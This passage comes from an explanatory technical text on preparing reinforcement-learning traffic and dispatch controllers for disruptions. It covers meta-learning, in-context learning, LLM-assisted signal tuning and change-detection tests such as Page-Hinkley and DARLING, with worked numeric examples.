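These simulations are particularly weak at modelling how drivers respond. In T-REX, the settings for which drivers hear about an incident and which divert are partly guesses. T-REX also covers only an hour at a time, so it misses the day-to-day route changes that follow a long closure. *Traffic Signal Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning Toward Enhanced Resilience* describes a controller trained in a model that includes these changes, but the evidence for that controller still comes from simulation. According to the AlphaGalileo press release *AI-enabled traffic signals help urban road networks recover faster from disruption*, the controller would need calibration with local detector and incident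 data before use in the field. It would also need checks against safety rules and trials under real disturbances with human oversight.

Other omissions are easier to spot. Al Rafi and colleagues simulated no pedestrians, and Kwesiga and colleagues left out right turns and did not calibrate their simulated drivers against real ones. The 2026 controller of Nguyen and colleagues had the lowest average travel time in every incident scenario they tried, ahead of five learned controllers and two rule-based ones. But they assumed that the controller receives the location of each incident and the number of blocked lanes as soon as the incident begins, whereas on a real street a person or a sensor has to detect the blockage first.

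## Training in advance for fast adaptation

An engineer who expects disruptions can train a policy that performs acceptably in many conditions without distinguishing between them, or one that infers the current conditions from its observations and adapts to them. An adaptive policy can come close to the best performance in each condition, but it makes mistakes while it is identifying the current one.

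### The price of tolerance

The earlier example of two routes to the depot can be extended with a third, C. At any given time either A or C is blocked, and the dispatcher isn't told which. The clear one takes 10 minutes and the blocked one 40, while B always takes 15. If the two conditions are equally likely, always taking A or always taking C averages 25 minutes, so B is the best fixed choice. But a dispatcher that knew which road was blocked could take the clear one and save 5 minutes on every trip. Those 5 minutes are the time lost by tolerating both conditions instead of adapting to each.

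Suppose an adaptive dispatcher makes three trips on A before deciding whether to switch, because travel times vary and one slow trip may be bad luck. If A is clear, it stays there, and n trips take 10n minutes. If A is blocked, the three trips take 120 minutes instead of the 30 they would have taken on C, and it then switches to C, so n trips take 10n + 90 minutes. The average of the two cases is 10n + 45 minutes, compared with 15n for always taking B. The adaptive dispatcher is therefore faster on average if the condition lasts more than 9 trips, and faster even when A is blocked if it lasts more than 18.

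If the blockage keeps moving between A and C, the dispatcher starts on the wrong road after every change and loses 90 minutes. Adapting then saves time overall only if the changes are more than 18 trips apart. A traffic signal that chooses a phase every ten seconds makes 360 decisions during an hour-long incident, so it has plenty of time to make up for a few bad ones. An ambulance dispatcher may handle only a handful of calls before the road reopens, and a 40-minute experiment could be fatal. Tolerance looks better for ambulances, unless the dispatcher can identify the condition without sending anyone, for example from a roadside detector.

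### Randomising the simulator

The simplest preparation is domain randomisation. Before each training episode, the program draws the simulator's settings at random from ranges that the engineer has chosen. The settings might include the level of demand, how fast people drive, which sensors work and which roads are open. The agent trains for one episode under those settings, and the program then draws new ones. Training aims for the weights θ with the highest average reward over the whole range, or

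maximise E[ J(θ, ξ) ]

where ξ stands for the settings drawn, J is the total reward they lead to, and E is the average over draws.

Because the target is an average, the frequency of each disruption matters. If A is blocked in a fraction p of the episodes and C in the rest, always taking A averages 10 + 30p minutes, which is less than B's 15 when p is below one sixth. An engineer who blocks A in one episode out of twenty, perhaps to match how often it happens, will get a dispatcher that always takes A and is as brittle as before. Blocking A more often in training than in reality fixes this, but the dispatcher then takes 5 minutes longer on ordinary days. The incident training described in the previous section was a form of domain randomisation, so this dependence on frequency makes its mixed results less surprising.

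The policy's inputs determine whether this training produces tolerance or adaptation. A network that receives only current observations has to compromise between conditions that look alike. If it also receives a record of recent trips, the same training rewards it for using the record to tell the conditions apart.

Even then, the policy may be unprepared for a change partway through an episode. Run and Ding warn that a model can generalise well to new tasks and still fail when the task changes while it is acting. If the simulator's settings stay fixed within each episode, the agent never encounters a case where it should disregard an earlier observation. The simulator therefore needs to close some roads and reopen others mid-episode.

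### Learning a good starting point

Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. Finn and colleagues introduced the best-known gradient-based method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), in 2017. MAML searches for initial weights from which one or a few training updates produce a good policy for any of the tasks.

Let L(θ, D) be the loss, a measure of how wrong a network with weights θ is on data D. In Q-learning it is the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γ max Q(s′, a′). The gradient, written ∇L, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights change, so a training update moves the weights the opposite way. Each round of meta-training has an inner update for every task i and one outer update:

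inner: θᵢ = θ − α ∇L(θ, Dᵢ)

outer: θ ← θ − β ∇ Σ L(θᵢ, D′ᵢ)

The inner update starts from the shared weights θ and takes a step of size α on data from one task. The program then collects fresh data D′ᵢ and measures the loss of the adapted weights θᵢ. The outer update moves θ, with step size β, to lower the total of these losses. Its gradient is with respect to θ, so it accounts for how changing θ would change the adapted weights. After meta-training, an engineer facing new conditions gathers a little data and runs only the inner update.

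A network with a single weight θ shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose one task has the loss θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and another (θ − 10)², which is lowest at 10. With α at 0.5, one inner update halves the weight on the first task and sets it to exactly 10 on the second, from any starting point. Ordinary training on the sum of the two losses settles at 6.67. One update from there solves the second task but leaves the weight at 3.33 on the first. Meta-training settles at 0, and one update from there solves both.

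A good starting point for adaptation can be a poor controller before it adapts. Before any update, the total loss is 100 at 0, compared with 33 at 6.67. An operator who deploys meta-learned weights without adapting them may do worse than with ordinary weights.

### MetaLight on unfamiliar traffic

In *MetaLight*, Zang and colleagues (2020) applied this idea to traffic signals, using a deep Q-network that can run at junctions of different shapes. They used traffic data from four cities, which *ModelLight* (2021), a later paper on meta-learned signal control, lists as Jinan, Hangzhou, Atlanta and Los Angeles. MetaLight learned faster in new scenarios than networks that started from random or conventionally trained weights. In *GeneraLight* (2020), Zhang, Liu and colleagues criticized MetaLight for dealing mainly with differences in actions and observations, as they were more concerned with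 differences in the traffic itself.

Taschin, Lazraq and colleagues (2025), in *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI*, tested MetaLight on those differences. They also used a tougher baseline, a copy of the same network trained from scratch for each new scenario. They simulated one junction with eight traffic movements. They made 25 training scenarios from five base traffic patterns by scaling the total volume up or down by up to 20% and then varying each movement by up to another 20%. In the first three test scenarios, the individual movements varied by a further 15%. In the last two, the mix of movements stayed closer to the training data but the total volume was 30% higher.

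The table gives average travel times in seconds. The unadapted controller is a network trained for one scenario and then used unchanged in the others.

| Test scenario | MetaLight, adapted | Retrained from scratch | Unadapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (different mix) | 97 | 79 | 85 |
| 2 (different mix) | 96 | 85 | 83 |
| 3 (different mix) | 101 | 96 | 106 |
| 4 (higher volume) | 116 | 110 | 124 |
| 5 (higher volume) | 153 | 147 | 245 |

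In scenarios 3 to 5, MetaLight came within about 5% of the retrained network's performance. It adapted in about 2 minutes, while retraining took about 2 hours, although MetaLight's initial training had taken 2.5 hours. The faster adaptation is well worth the small performance gap during an incident, which may end before retraining finishes. Until then, the practical alternative is the unadapted controller, and in scenario 5 MetaLight's travel time was 92 seconds shorter than that controller's.

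MetaLight performed badly in scenarios 1 and 2. It was 22% slower than the retrained network in scenario 1, and slower than the unadapted controller in both scenarios. The comparison with the unadapted controller is a little unfair, because that controller had trained for one of the two scenarios. Still, an operator who ran MetaLight's two-minute adaptation step in these scenarios would have ended up with a worse controller than one that was already available.

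Taschin and colleagues attribute the failures to distance from the training traffic. They measure it with the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

D = Σ P(i) log [ P(i) / P′(i) ]

where P(i) is the share of vehicles making movement i in training, P′(i) is the share in the test, and the sum runs over the movements. Identical mixes give zero. For a sense of scale, if two movements had equal traffic in training and split 80 to 20 in the test, D would be about 0.22 with natural logarithms. MetaLight's performance held steady up to about 0.12 and deteriorated at greater distances, with scenario 1 at 0.209.

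The formula uses only shares and ignores total volume, which the second half of the study suggests is important. That half used real traffic counts from a junction in Orem, Utah, in the morning, at midday and in the late afternoon. MetaLight, trained on midday traffic, beat the retrained network in the morning (61 seconds against 65) but not in the afternoon (90 against 89), when the unadapted controller was fastest at 85 seconds. By the formula, the afternoon should have been the easier change, because its mix is only about 0.08 from the midday mix, compared with about 0.20 for the morning. But the afternoon also had 1,973 vehicles an hour, compared with roughly 1,250 at the other times.

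These gaps are small, and the tables give a single figure for each case, with no spread across training runs. In one case the network retrained for the new traffic took 82 seconds, while the unadapted one took 71, so random variation between training runs may account for several seconds. The distance is probably a useful warning sign, but a low value does not guarantee that adaptation will work.

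Taschin and colleagues suspect the cause is that MetaLight takes too few inner updates. Q-learning passes information back one step at a time, as in the earlier example of the three stretches of road, so a few updates may not be enough for information about changed traffic to reach the decisions that depend on it. They trained versions with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 updates. Travel time improved slightly up to 3 updates and then got worse, possibly because it is hard to meta-train a network to withstand a long series of updates.

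### Adapting without changing the weights

A policy can also adapt with its weights frozen if its input includes a record of recent experience, called the context. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "in-context reinforcement learning" for agents that solve new tasks by conditioning on such records, without updating any parameters. The same network produces different actions for different contexts, so a dispatcher whose last three trips on A were slow can choose C without a training step.

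To do this well, the network has to compute something close to a Bayesian belief about its conditions. In the notation of Run and Ding,

b(ξ) ∝ p(ξ) Π p_ξ(o′, r | o, a)

Here ξ is the hidden condition, p(ξ) is its probability before any evidence, and the product runs over the steps in the context. Each factor is the probability, under condition ξ, of the observation o′ and reward r that followed action a at observation o. Suppose 80% of trips on A are late when it is blocked and 20% when it is clear. Each late trip then multiplies the odds of a blockage by 4, and each punctual trip divides them by 4. If the odds start even, three late trips raise the probability of a blockage to 98%.

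This formula treats the whole context as evidence about one unchanging condition, so it adjusts slowly after an abrupt change. The dispatcher needs ten late trips to get back to even odds if ten punctual ones precede the blockage, or a hundred if a hundred precede it. Including the possibility of change in the calculation fixes this. With a 1% chance of a switch before each trip, three late trips push the probability of a blockage just past one half, however long the good run before them.

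Run and Ding call the first pattern context inertia, and argue that networks will not reliably learn to avoid it unless their training data includes old evidence that has become wrong. This is a concern for the two standard training methods, which Son, Lee and Kim describe in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025). In algorithm distillation, researchers run an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks and save its complete learning histories. They then train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each action from the history before it. To predict well, the transformer has to reproduce the algorithm's improvement as well as its final behaviour. The second method, the decision-pretrained transformer, learns to predict the best action instead of the one the algorithm took. Neither method trains the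 network to discount old successes if every history comes from a task that never changed.

In *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025) compare transformers that reproduce different learning algorithms. They measure dynamic regret, the total reward lost relative to the best choice at each step. A transformer that reproduces LinUCB, an algorithm built for unchanging rewards, can have regret that grows in proportion to the number of decisions T, so it may never catch up. But they prove that a transformer can also reproduce strategies that forget and restart, and its regret then grows roughly as √(JT), where J is the number of stretches between changes. For 10,000 decisions and three changes (J = 4), that is about 200 if each decision can lose at most 1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

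The guarantee is better evidence of what a transformer can represent than of what training will produce. The full bound has another term for imperfect training, which grows as T²/√N for T decisions and N training histories. Bringing it below √T takes more than T³ histories, or more than a trillion for 10,000 decisions. Worst-case bounds are often very pessimistic, and Chen, Ito and Imaizumi report that in experiments their transformers matched or beat specialised algorithms. Their measure of change covers only rewards, so it includes a change in the duration of a one-step trip but not a closure that alters where a longer journey leads.

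Run and Ding's survey reports no experiments of its own and cites limited direct evidence on abrupt change. In one of its examples, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the language model Llama 3.1 on Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes. They report that, without further training, the model could solve maps it had never encountered and adapt when the environment changed. In the published version, they call their findings a proof of concept, which seems right given the small grid.

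Run and Ding detail a stricter test that holds the present situation constant and varies the context. For a road closure, the tester would give the policy no history, then only trips made since the closure, and then those trips plus some excellent ones from before it. The drop in performance from the second case to the third measures how much stale evidence misleads the policy. The tester should also restore the old condition, to catch a policy that discards everything old.

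### Language models and unforeseen incidents

Large language models are prepared in a different way, because their training text describes events that no traffic simulator includes, such as burst water mains and overturned lorries. Most earlier attempts had the language model operate the traffic lights itself. Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) argue in *Virtual Traffic Police* that language models are too slow for decisions needed in under a second, and that a mistake could give a green light to a blocked road. They instead let an ordinary controller operate the lights and have the language model adjust that controller's settings.

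One such setting is the rate at which vehicles can leave a lane on a green light. In the earlier max-pressure example, the rates were equal, and eastbound traffic went first because its pressure was 7 and the northbound pressure was 2. If a crash cuts the eastbound rate to a fifth of normal, the correct eastbound weight is 1.4, which is less than 2, so northbound traffic should go first. A controller that still assumes the normal rate will keep giving green time to a lane that can hardly use it. The language model receives the time, location and type of the incident, looks up related reports and notes on how the controller works, and proposes new settings. It then checks its own output and updates the database for next time.

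Wei and colleagues tried the scheme with two adaptive controllers in four simulated cases and reported that it made signal control significantly more efficient and reliable during unforeseen incidents. They designed it for isolated junctions and left whole networks to future work.

Updating the database is a form of adaptation through context, because the stored experience changes while the language model's weights stay the same. After an update, the system has experience of that kind of incident to draw on, so only the first encounter tests how it copes with the unforeseen. The scheme also depends on a description of the incident. Wei and colleagues assume that cameras or drivers' reports will provide one, so the controller does not have to work out what has happened, which is the hard part of the three-route example.

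Stored experience can also go out of date. Run and Ding point out that written advice stays fluent and authoritative after it becomes wrong. A note to avoid a closed bridge, for example, reads the same after the bridge reopens. They also cite studies in which language models needed summaries or other help from conventional algorithms to explore reliably, so relying on a model to check its old notes unprompted would be unwise.

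### Beyond the training range

The main objection to training for adaptation is that it works only near the tasks used in training. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues wrote in 2022 that meta-learned policies are often effective only on the exact distribution of tasks they trained on. Xu, Li and Ren (2024) begin with the same criticism in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Robust to Distributional Shift Via Performing Lifelong In-Context Learning*, and MetaLight's results in scenarios 1 and 2 are consistent with it.

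An adaptive policy can also do worse than a tolerant one outside the range of changes it was trained on. A dispatcher trained on the three-route example learns that when A is slow, C is clear. If a flood blocks both, it may switch back and forth between two 40-minute routes, each time treating a delay on one as evidence that the other is clear. In training it never needed to try B, which would still take 15 minutes.

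The most direct reply is to widen the range of training tasks. In *OmniRL*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained an in-context model on hundreds of thousands of tasks, generated by randomising the transitions and rewards of Markov decision processes. The conference version, *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, stresses that the tasks should share as little structure as possible, so that the model has to learn from experience. This breadth probably makes adaptation slower. A controller needs one reliable yes-or-no clue to tell two conditions apart, but about ten to identify one condition among a thousand, and for a delivery dispatcher each clue may be a late van. A dispatcher trained for a city, where most roads stay open, can adapt with fewer clues.

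Taschin and colleagues note that the generator in *GeneraLight* produces traffic similar to the existing data. For the additional tasks, they propose a generator that searches for traffic to which the controller adapts badly. This would probably have found something like scenario 1 before deployment, but it would still be limited to traffic the simulator can represent.

Other approaches change the policy. Ajay and colleagues train a population of meta-policies, each robust to a different amount of shift, so that a cautious one is available when conditions are far from normal. In the flood example, that would be the dispatcher that takes B. Xu and colleagues train a transformer to infer a probability distribution over the best policy from its accumulated experience, without changing its weights. This accounts for uncertainty, which should help if the distribution reflects how uncertain the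 best policy actually is. Both methods address rewards or dynamics that differ from those in training, but designers must still decide how large a shift to prepare for.

Taschin and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot handle every shift that will occur in a city. Besides better models, they suggest monitoring the traffic and switching to a different kind of policy when conditions leave the range in which the learned one is reliable.

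## Detecting that conditions have changed

Switching a controller's policy or starting to retrain it at the right time requires knowing that conditions have changed. Sometimes people already know, for example because the city planned a road closure. Otherwise the operator needs a change detector, a statistical test that monitors a signal and raises an alarm when the signal departs from its past behaviour.

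### What to monitor

Reward is the obvious signal of change because it measures what the operator cares about, but it often arrives late. If the dispatcher's reward is based on the duration of each completed journey, a van can sit in a queue for half an hour before the reward reflects any delay.

Prediction errors can give earlier evidence. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes robots with a world model, a network that predicts the robot's next observations and rewards. The method counts an error outside the normal range in either prediction as a change. It uses both because reward can be sparse or delayed, while errors in the predicted observations do not show whether the change affects the task. For example, repainting a bridge might increase the error in predicted camera images without slowing any vans.

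In 168 trials with a deliberate disturbance, reported in *The Informational Cost of Agency* (2026), a monitor that tracked individual transitions raised the alarm after a median of 42 observation windows, compared with 184 for one that tracked reward.

An engineer can also monitor the observations directly, for example by comparing today's mix of traffic with the mix in the training data. This requires no world model, but it is an unreliable sign of performance, because the mix can change harmlessly and a road can close without changing the dispatcher's inputs.

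Whatever measurement is monitored, the engineer has to choose an alarm threshold, and a threshold that gives earlier alarms also gives more false ones. A common choice is three standard deviations from the mean. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, this produces a false alarm about once in 370 readings, or roughly once an hour for a traffic signal that takes a reading every ten seconds. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, for teams of learning agents, a lower threshold brought earlier detection but many more false and repeated alarms.

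The best setting for a detector depends on how often conditions change. Suppose each false alarm wastes 100 minutes of the dispatcher's time on needless experiments, and each trip between a closure and its detection wastes 25. A sensitive detector raises one false alarm a day and takes two trips to detect a closure. A cautious one raises one false alarm every four weeks and takes six trips. With one closure a week, the dispatcher loses 750 minutes a week using the sensitive detector and 175 using the cautious one. The losses are about equal only if a road closes every day.

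### The Page-Hinkley test

One of the most popular detectors dates from a 1954 paper by Page and later work by Hinkley in 1971. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) points out that it is mathematically equivalent to the CUSUM chart, which factories use for quality control. To detect a fall in reward, the test keeps a running sum G, which starts at zero:

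G(t) = max(0, G(t − 1) + m(t) − x(t) − δ)

Here x(t) is the latest reward, m(t) is the average of all rewards up to and including x(t), and δ is a tolerance for small fluctuations. A reward more than δ below the average increases the sum G, and any better reward reduces it, though never below zero. The test raises an alarm when G exceeds a threshold λ.

Suppose the dispatcher has made five ordinary trips on route A, and then the route slows to 16 minutes. The tolerance is 1 and the threshold is 8.

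| Trip | Reward x | Average m | m − x − δ | Sum G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −10.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | −9 | −9.50 | −1.50 | 0 |
| 3 | −11 | −10.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 4 | −10 | −10.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | −10 | −10.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 6 | −16 | −11.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 7 | −16 | −11.71 | 3.29 | 7.29 |
| 8 | −16 | −12.25 | 2.75 | 10.04 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the third slow trip. In the earlier example, the plain Q-learner needed 18 such trips before it switched routes. If only the sixth trip had been slow, the sum would have returned to zero within three ordinary trips, with no alarm. But a single trip of 21 minutes would have set off a false alarm.

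Raising the threshold to 30 prevents that false alarm but can make the test miss a real change. The average includes the slow trips, so it drifts towards the new travel time and each slow trip adds less to the sum. If the slow trips begin after only five ordinary ones, the sum peaks at about 26 and then declines, so the alarm never comes. If they begin after 100, the average moves much more slowly, and the alarm comes on the seventh slow trip. The test therefore works best with a long record of ordinary conditions, and if it misses a change at first, it may never detect it.

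Successive readings from a road are also seldom independent. A long queue now usually means a long queue ten seconds from now, so one random surge can raise the sum repeatedly. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) reports that the test raised about ten times too many alarms when applied to every sample in a stream of correlated measurements. The paper's solution was to average the samples in blocks of 100 and test the averages. The settings came from 20 recordings without changes, kept separate from the evaluation data, which is a sensible way to set a threshold for any controller. Replacing the system's own detector with Page-Hinkley barely changed the results when false alarms were held to the same level. Most of the benefit came from how the system adapted after the alarm.

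### How MORPHIN responds to an alarm

*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, January 2026) introduced MORPHIN, which combines the Page-Hinkley test with Q-learning. MORPHIN stores its action values in a table, with one entry for each state-action pair, and never clears the table.

At the end of each episode, MORPHIN applies the test to its total reward. De la Rosa and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.5 and a threshold of 300 by trial, to suit the size of the rewards. If the total stays 100 points below its average and the average barely moves, the test raises the alarm on the fourth bad episode.

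An alarm resets exploration. MORPHIN sets the probability of a random action to

ε = ε_min + (1 − ε_min) e^(−dn)

where n is the number of episodes since the last alarm and d controls how fast exploration declines. At n = 0 the probability is 1, so immediately after an alarm every action is random. That is harmless in a simulator, but a dispatcher with two routes would send half its vans down the closed road, and it would do the same after a false alarm.

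The learning rate rises with surprise. The surprise is the size of the prediction error, |r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)|, and the learning rate is

α* = α + (α_max − α) / (1 + e^(k − surprise))

with k set to 5. Suppose the base rate α is 0.1 and the maximum is 0.5. With no surprise the rate is about 0.10, with a surprise of 5 it is 0.3, and with a surprise of 30 it is practically 0.5. When a trip on A unexpectedly takes 40 minutes instead of 10, A's value falls from −10 to −25, and the dispatcher prefers B after one bad trip instead of two. This adjustment happens at every step, whether or not there has been an alarm, so the agent also overreacts to an isolated piece of bad luck.

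When a new action becomes available, MORPHIN adds a row to the table with a zero for every state and resets exploration, as it does when the test raises an alarm. The dispatcher's other values are all negative, so a new tunnel valued at zero looks like the best route and the dispatcher tries it at once. If the rewards were positive, the tunnel would look like the worst route, and the agent would try it only through exploration. A neural network doesn't store its values in a table, so it needs other methods for adding actions.

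De la Rosa and colleagues first tested MORPHIN on a 9 × 9 grid, where the agent starts in the centre and earns 100 points for reaching a goal in one corner. Every 300 episodes the goal moved to the opposite corner. Over 1,000 runs of 1,500 episodes, MORPHIN averaged about 23,300 steps per run, compared with 40,700 for plain Q-learning. MORPHIN settled on a good route 136 episodes after the first move, 175 after the second and 168 after the third. Plain Q-learning took 256 episodes after the first move and did not settle within 300 episodes of the second or third. In another experiment, the agent gained the ability to jump after 300 episodes. MORPHIN found a better route that used the jump, while plain Q-learning kept to a worse one.

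The comparison favors MORPHIN because the plain Q-learner's exploration declined once and never rose again, which was a serious handicap in the earlier example of the reopened road. A Q-learner that kept exploring at a small constant rate would have been a better test of how much the detector contributes.

The traffic experiment simulated a two-lane junction where traffic became heavier at episode 3,000. The test raised an alarm and MORPHIN recovered quickly, while the plain Q-learner performed badly for a long time. The alarm also made more aggressive signal phases, designed for heavy traffic, available to MORPHIN, so better actions may explain part of its recovery. At episode 8,000 traffic became lighter, and the test raised no alarm. De la Rosa and colleagues explain that the new rewards fell within the range the agent had received before, so they did not push the sum past the threshold.

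### Why an improvement can go unseen

The missed change did little visible damage, since both agents scored better in the lighter traffic. But reward can rise when conditions become easier even if the policy is now a poor choice, so we cannot tell from the scores alone whether the agents could have done better still.

Some tests are one-sided and detect only deterioration. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a test for falls in reward that has more statistical power in the long run than a simple threshold on the average. The formula above is also one-sided. To detect improvements, an engineer can run a second sum with the signs of m and x reversed, as *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) does.

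A two-sided test still misses the reopening of route A, because by then the dispatcher is using B. Trips on B take 15 minutes before and after the reopening, so neither sum moves. An exploratory trip on A at 10 minutes adds about 4 to the upward sum, but each trip on B then subtracts about 1. With one trip in 40 on A, the sum is usually back at zero long before the next trip on A.

Pooling the two routes also causes false alarms. While A is closed, each exploratory trip on it takes 40 minutes and adds about 24 to the downward sum, enough to exceed the threshold of 8 even though nothing has changed. The engineer can avoid both problems by keeping a separate record for each action and making sure the agent keeps trying every action.

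### DARLING and the cost of regular probing

In April 2026, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, proposed a method that does this and analysed its dynamic regret, the measure used earlier to count the minutes lost in the two-route example. Over T episodes, its formula is

R = Σ [ V*(t) − V(t) ]

where V*(t) is the expected total reward in episode t under the best policy for the conditions in that episode, and V(t) is the expected total under the policy the agent used.

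The standard matters because a stale policy can look optimal when compared with the best single policy for the whole run. Suppose A is closed for 100 trips out of 1,000. Always taking A averages 13 minutes per trip and always taking B averages 15, so a frozen dispatcher that always takes A has no regret by that measure. Its dynamic regret is 2,500 minutes, because taking B would have saved 25 minutes on each of the 100 trips when A was closed.

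DARLING wraps a learning algorithm designed for unchanging conditions. At regular intervals it inserts a probing episode in which every action is random, and it uses the results only to test for change. For each combination of state, action and step in the episode, it keeps one record of rewards and another of which states followed. If it detects a change in any record, it discards all the records and restarts the learning algorithm from scratch.

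In the experiments, the detector was a generalised likelihood ratio test. It tries every way of splitting a record into an earlier and a later part, and calculates

n₁ kl(μ₁, μ) + n₂ kl(μ₂, μ)

where kl(x, y) = x ln(x/y) + (1 − x) ln[(1 − x)/(1 − y)]. The two parts contain n₁ and n₂ samples with averages μ₁ and μ₂, and μ is the average of the whole record. The alarm sounds if the result for any split reaches ln(n^1.5/δ), where n is the total number of samples and δ is a small number that limits false alarms.

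For a run of 50,000 episodes, Gerogiannis and colleagues set δ to about 0.0045. Suppose a record contains a 1 for each van that got through on a road and a 0 for each that did not. After ten 1s and four 0s, the test statistic is 8.4, below the threshold of 9.4. A fifth 0 raises the statistic to 9.55, which triggers the alarm because it exceeds the threshold, which has risen to 9.47.

Five samples can take a long time to collect, because only probing episodes count. A sample arrives once in 400 episodes on average if one episode in 20 is a probe, random actions reach the relevant junction in one probe in 10, and there are two roads to choose from. The alarm then comes about 2,000 episodes after the closure.

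The proof divides the run into the periods between changes. In each period, the agent loses reward in three ways: through late detection, through random actions in the probing episodes, and through the learning algorithm's own mistakes while it learns the new conditions. With a suitable probing frequency, the first two losses do not grow faster than the third. For good algorithms the third grows roughly as the square root of the length of the period, so splitting a run into four equal periods doubles the total. In general, the dynamic regret grows no faster than

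√(S A H³ N T)

up to logarithmic factors, for S states, A actions, H steps per episode, N changes and T episodes. Gerogiannis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a slower rate of growth in the worst case. DARLING achieves this without knowing N in advance.

The guarantee requires that random actions can reach every state at every step with at least some minimum probability. Changes must be far enough apart for the agent to collect enough samples before and after each one. The learning algorithm must be close to optimal under fixed conditions, and the detector's delay must grow only logarithmically with the length of the run. A version for problems with a known linear structure allows infinitely many states but still requires a finite number of actions. The spacing requirement would be hard to meet in a city if, as in the example above, detection took thousands of trips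 and most closures lasted a day.

DARLING earned the highest total reward on all ten simulated benchmarks, each run for 50,000 episodes. This held when conditions changed abruptly at random times, up to 659 times per run on average, and DARLING also did well when they drifted gradually. Most of the experiments violated the assumptions of the proof, which might suggest that the method is more robust than the proof guarantees.

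DARLING's lead on the smallest benchmark may instead have come from its underlying learning algorithm. The benchmark has 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode. For a problem of this size, the published formula gives one probe in about 5,200 episodes until the first alarm, or ten probes in the whole run. The likelihood ratio test cannot raise an alarm from a record with fewer than 14 samples, and each probe adds at most one sample to any record. If the experiments followed the formula, the detector never fired on this benchmark and could not have produced the lead. Gerogiannis and colleagues raise a similar objection to an earlier method, MASTER, whose detector they calculate would need at least 10^19 episodes to trigger. They compared DARLING with other methods for changing environments, but comparing it with the same learning algorithm without a detector would have settled the question.

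### Faults that ordinary behaviour hides

Regular probing tries everything at random, which is wasteful when only a few things are likely to break. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, September 2026) studies a more targeted approach to faults that leave the controller's ordinary behaviour unchanged.

Their basic example is a machine with several motors, one of which loses strength. If the motor now delivers a fraction g of the force requested, a request for force a produces g × a. A policy that never uses that motor always requests zero, and gets zero whatever g is. The healthy and faulty machines therefore produce exactly the same observations and rewards, so no test of those data can tell them apart. The fault matters only when the machine gets a new task that needs the motor. Similarly, a dispatcher that never sends ambulances through a tunnel cannot learn from their trips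 that the tunnel has flooded, and may send one there when the main road closes.

Nguyen and Huynh give the controller a library of short test movements, each designed to exercise one motor. Before deployment, they predict the response of a healthy machine and that of a machine with a known fault. The difference between the two predictions is a list of numbers, h. After a test, the controller calculates the difference r between the actual response and the healthy prediction, and then the score

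S = (r · h) / |h|

The score is high when the machine deviates in the direction a fault would cause. If that direction, h, is (3, 4), a deviation of (3, 4) scores 5, while an equally large deviation of (4, −3) scores 0 and probably has another cause. The controller uses the scores to update the probability that each motor is faulty, then chooses the next test by how much it should reduce the expected loss relative to the resources the test uses.

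The controller then estimates how much strength the motor has left, adjusts its policies and calculates a cautious estimate of the return on each possible future task. For 90% confidence, this is the predicted average minus three standard deviations. If the estimate for a task is too low, the controller hands that task to a fallback.

On four simulated robots, this method detected 76% of the faults, compared with 60% for the best alternative method of choosing tests and 34% for choosing at random. Those rates cover only trials with a fault, so they do not measure false alarms. In a broader comparison, the method detected 99.5% of faults in a swimming robot but only 16.5% in a humanoid, where one alternative detected 24%. Mild faults were hard to detect because the response was barely larger than the noise.

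The method assumes that at most one part fails and that the effects resemble those of a fault the engineer has modelled. Nguyen and Huynh also tested it on inventory control, where the "fault" was a supplier delivering only part of each order. In that test, it wrongly declared the controller ready for a task in 4% to 8% of cases, compared with about 1% or fewer for the best alternatives. They attribute this to delivery times and backlogs, which delay the effects of an order. Road traffic has similar delays, as a blocked lane can take many minutes to affect a distant junction, so the inventory result may be the better guide to how the method would perform in a city.

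### Changes that somebody announces

A city can avoid much of this trouble by telling the controller about changes the city already knows of. NS-Gym, the set of test environments by Keplinger and colleagues introduced earlier, separates a runtime monitor, which detects changes, from a model updater, which works out the new transition probabilities. The agent can receive three levels of notification.

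A basic notification is a yes-or-no flag for each parameter of the environment. If the flag for route A changes, the dispatcher can explore A again, give its old records less weight or hand control to a fallback. But the flag does not indicate whether A has become slower or faster.

A detailed notification also gives the size of the change. Once told that A now takes 30 minutes longer, the dispatcher can lower A's value from −10 to −40 and switch to B without losing a trip. This works less well for changes in probabilities, because NS-Gym then reports only a distance between the old and new distributions, which doesn't show the direction of the change.

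With a full environment model, the agent receives a copy of the environment to try out actions in before choosing one. A dispatcher could use it to find the best route through dozens of junctions, accounting for the closure's effects on other roads. The copy is up to date only if the user also turns on detailed notifications. Otherwise it represents the environment before the change, and the agent can detect that the copy is outdated but has no newer one.

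Even the full model describes only present conditions. When a closure is planned, the city also knows the start and end dates and can train a policy for the closure before it begins. Announcing the end is at least as valuable as announcing the start, because the learning dispatcher in the two-route example lost far more time after the reopening than after the closure.

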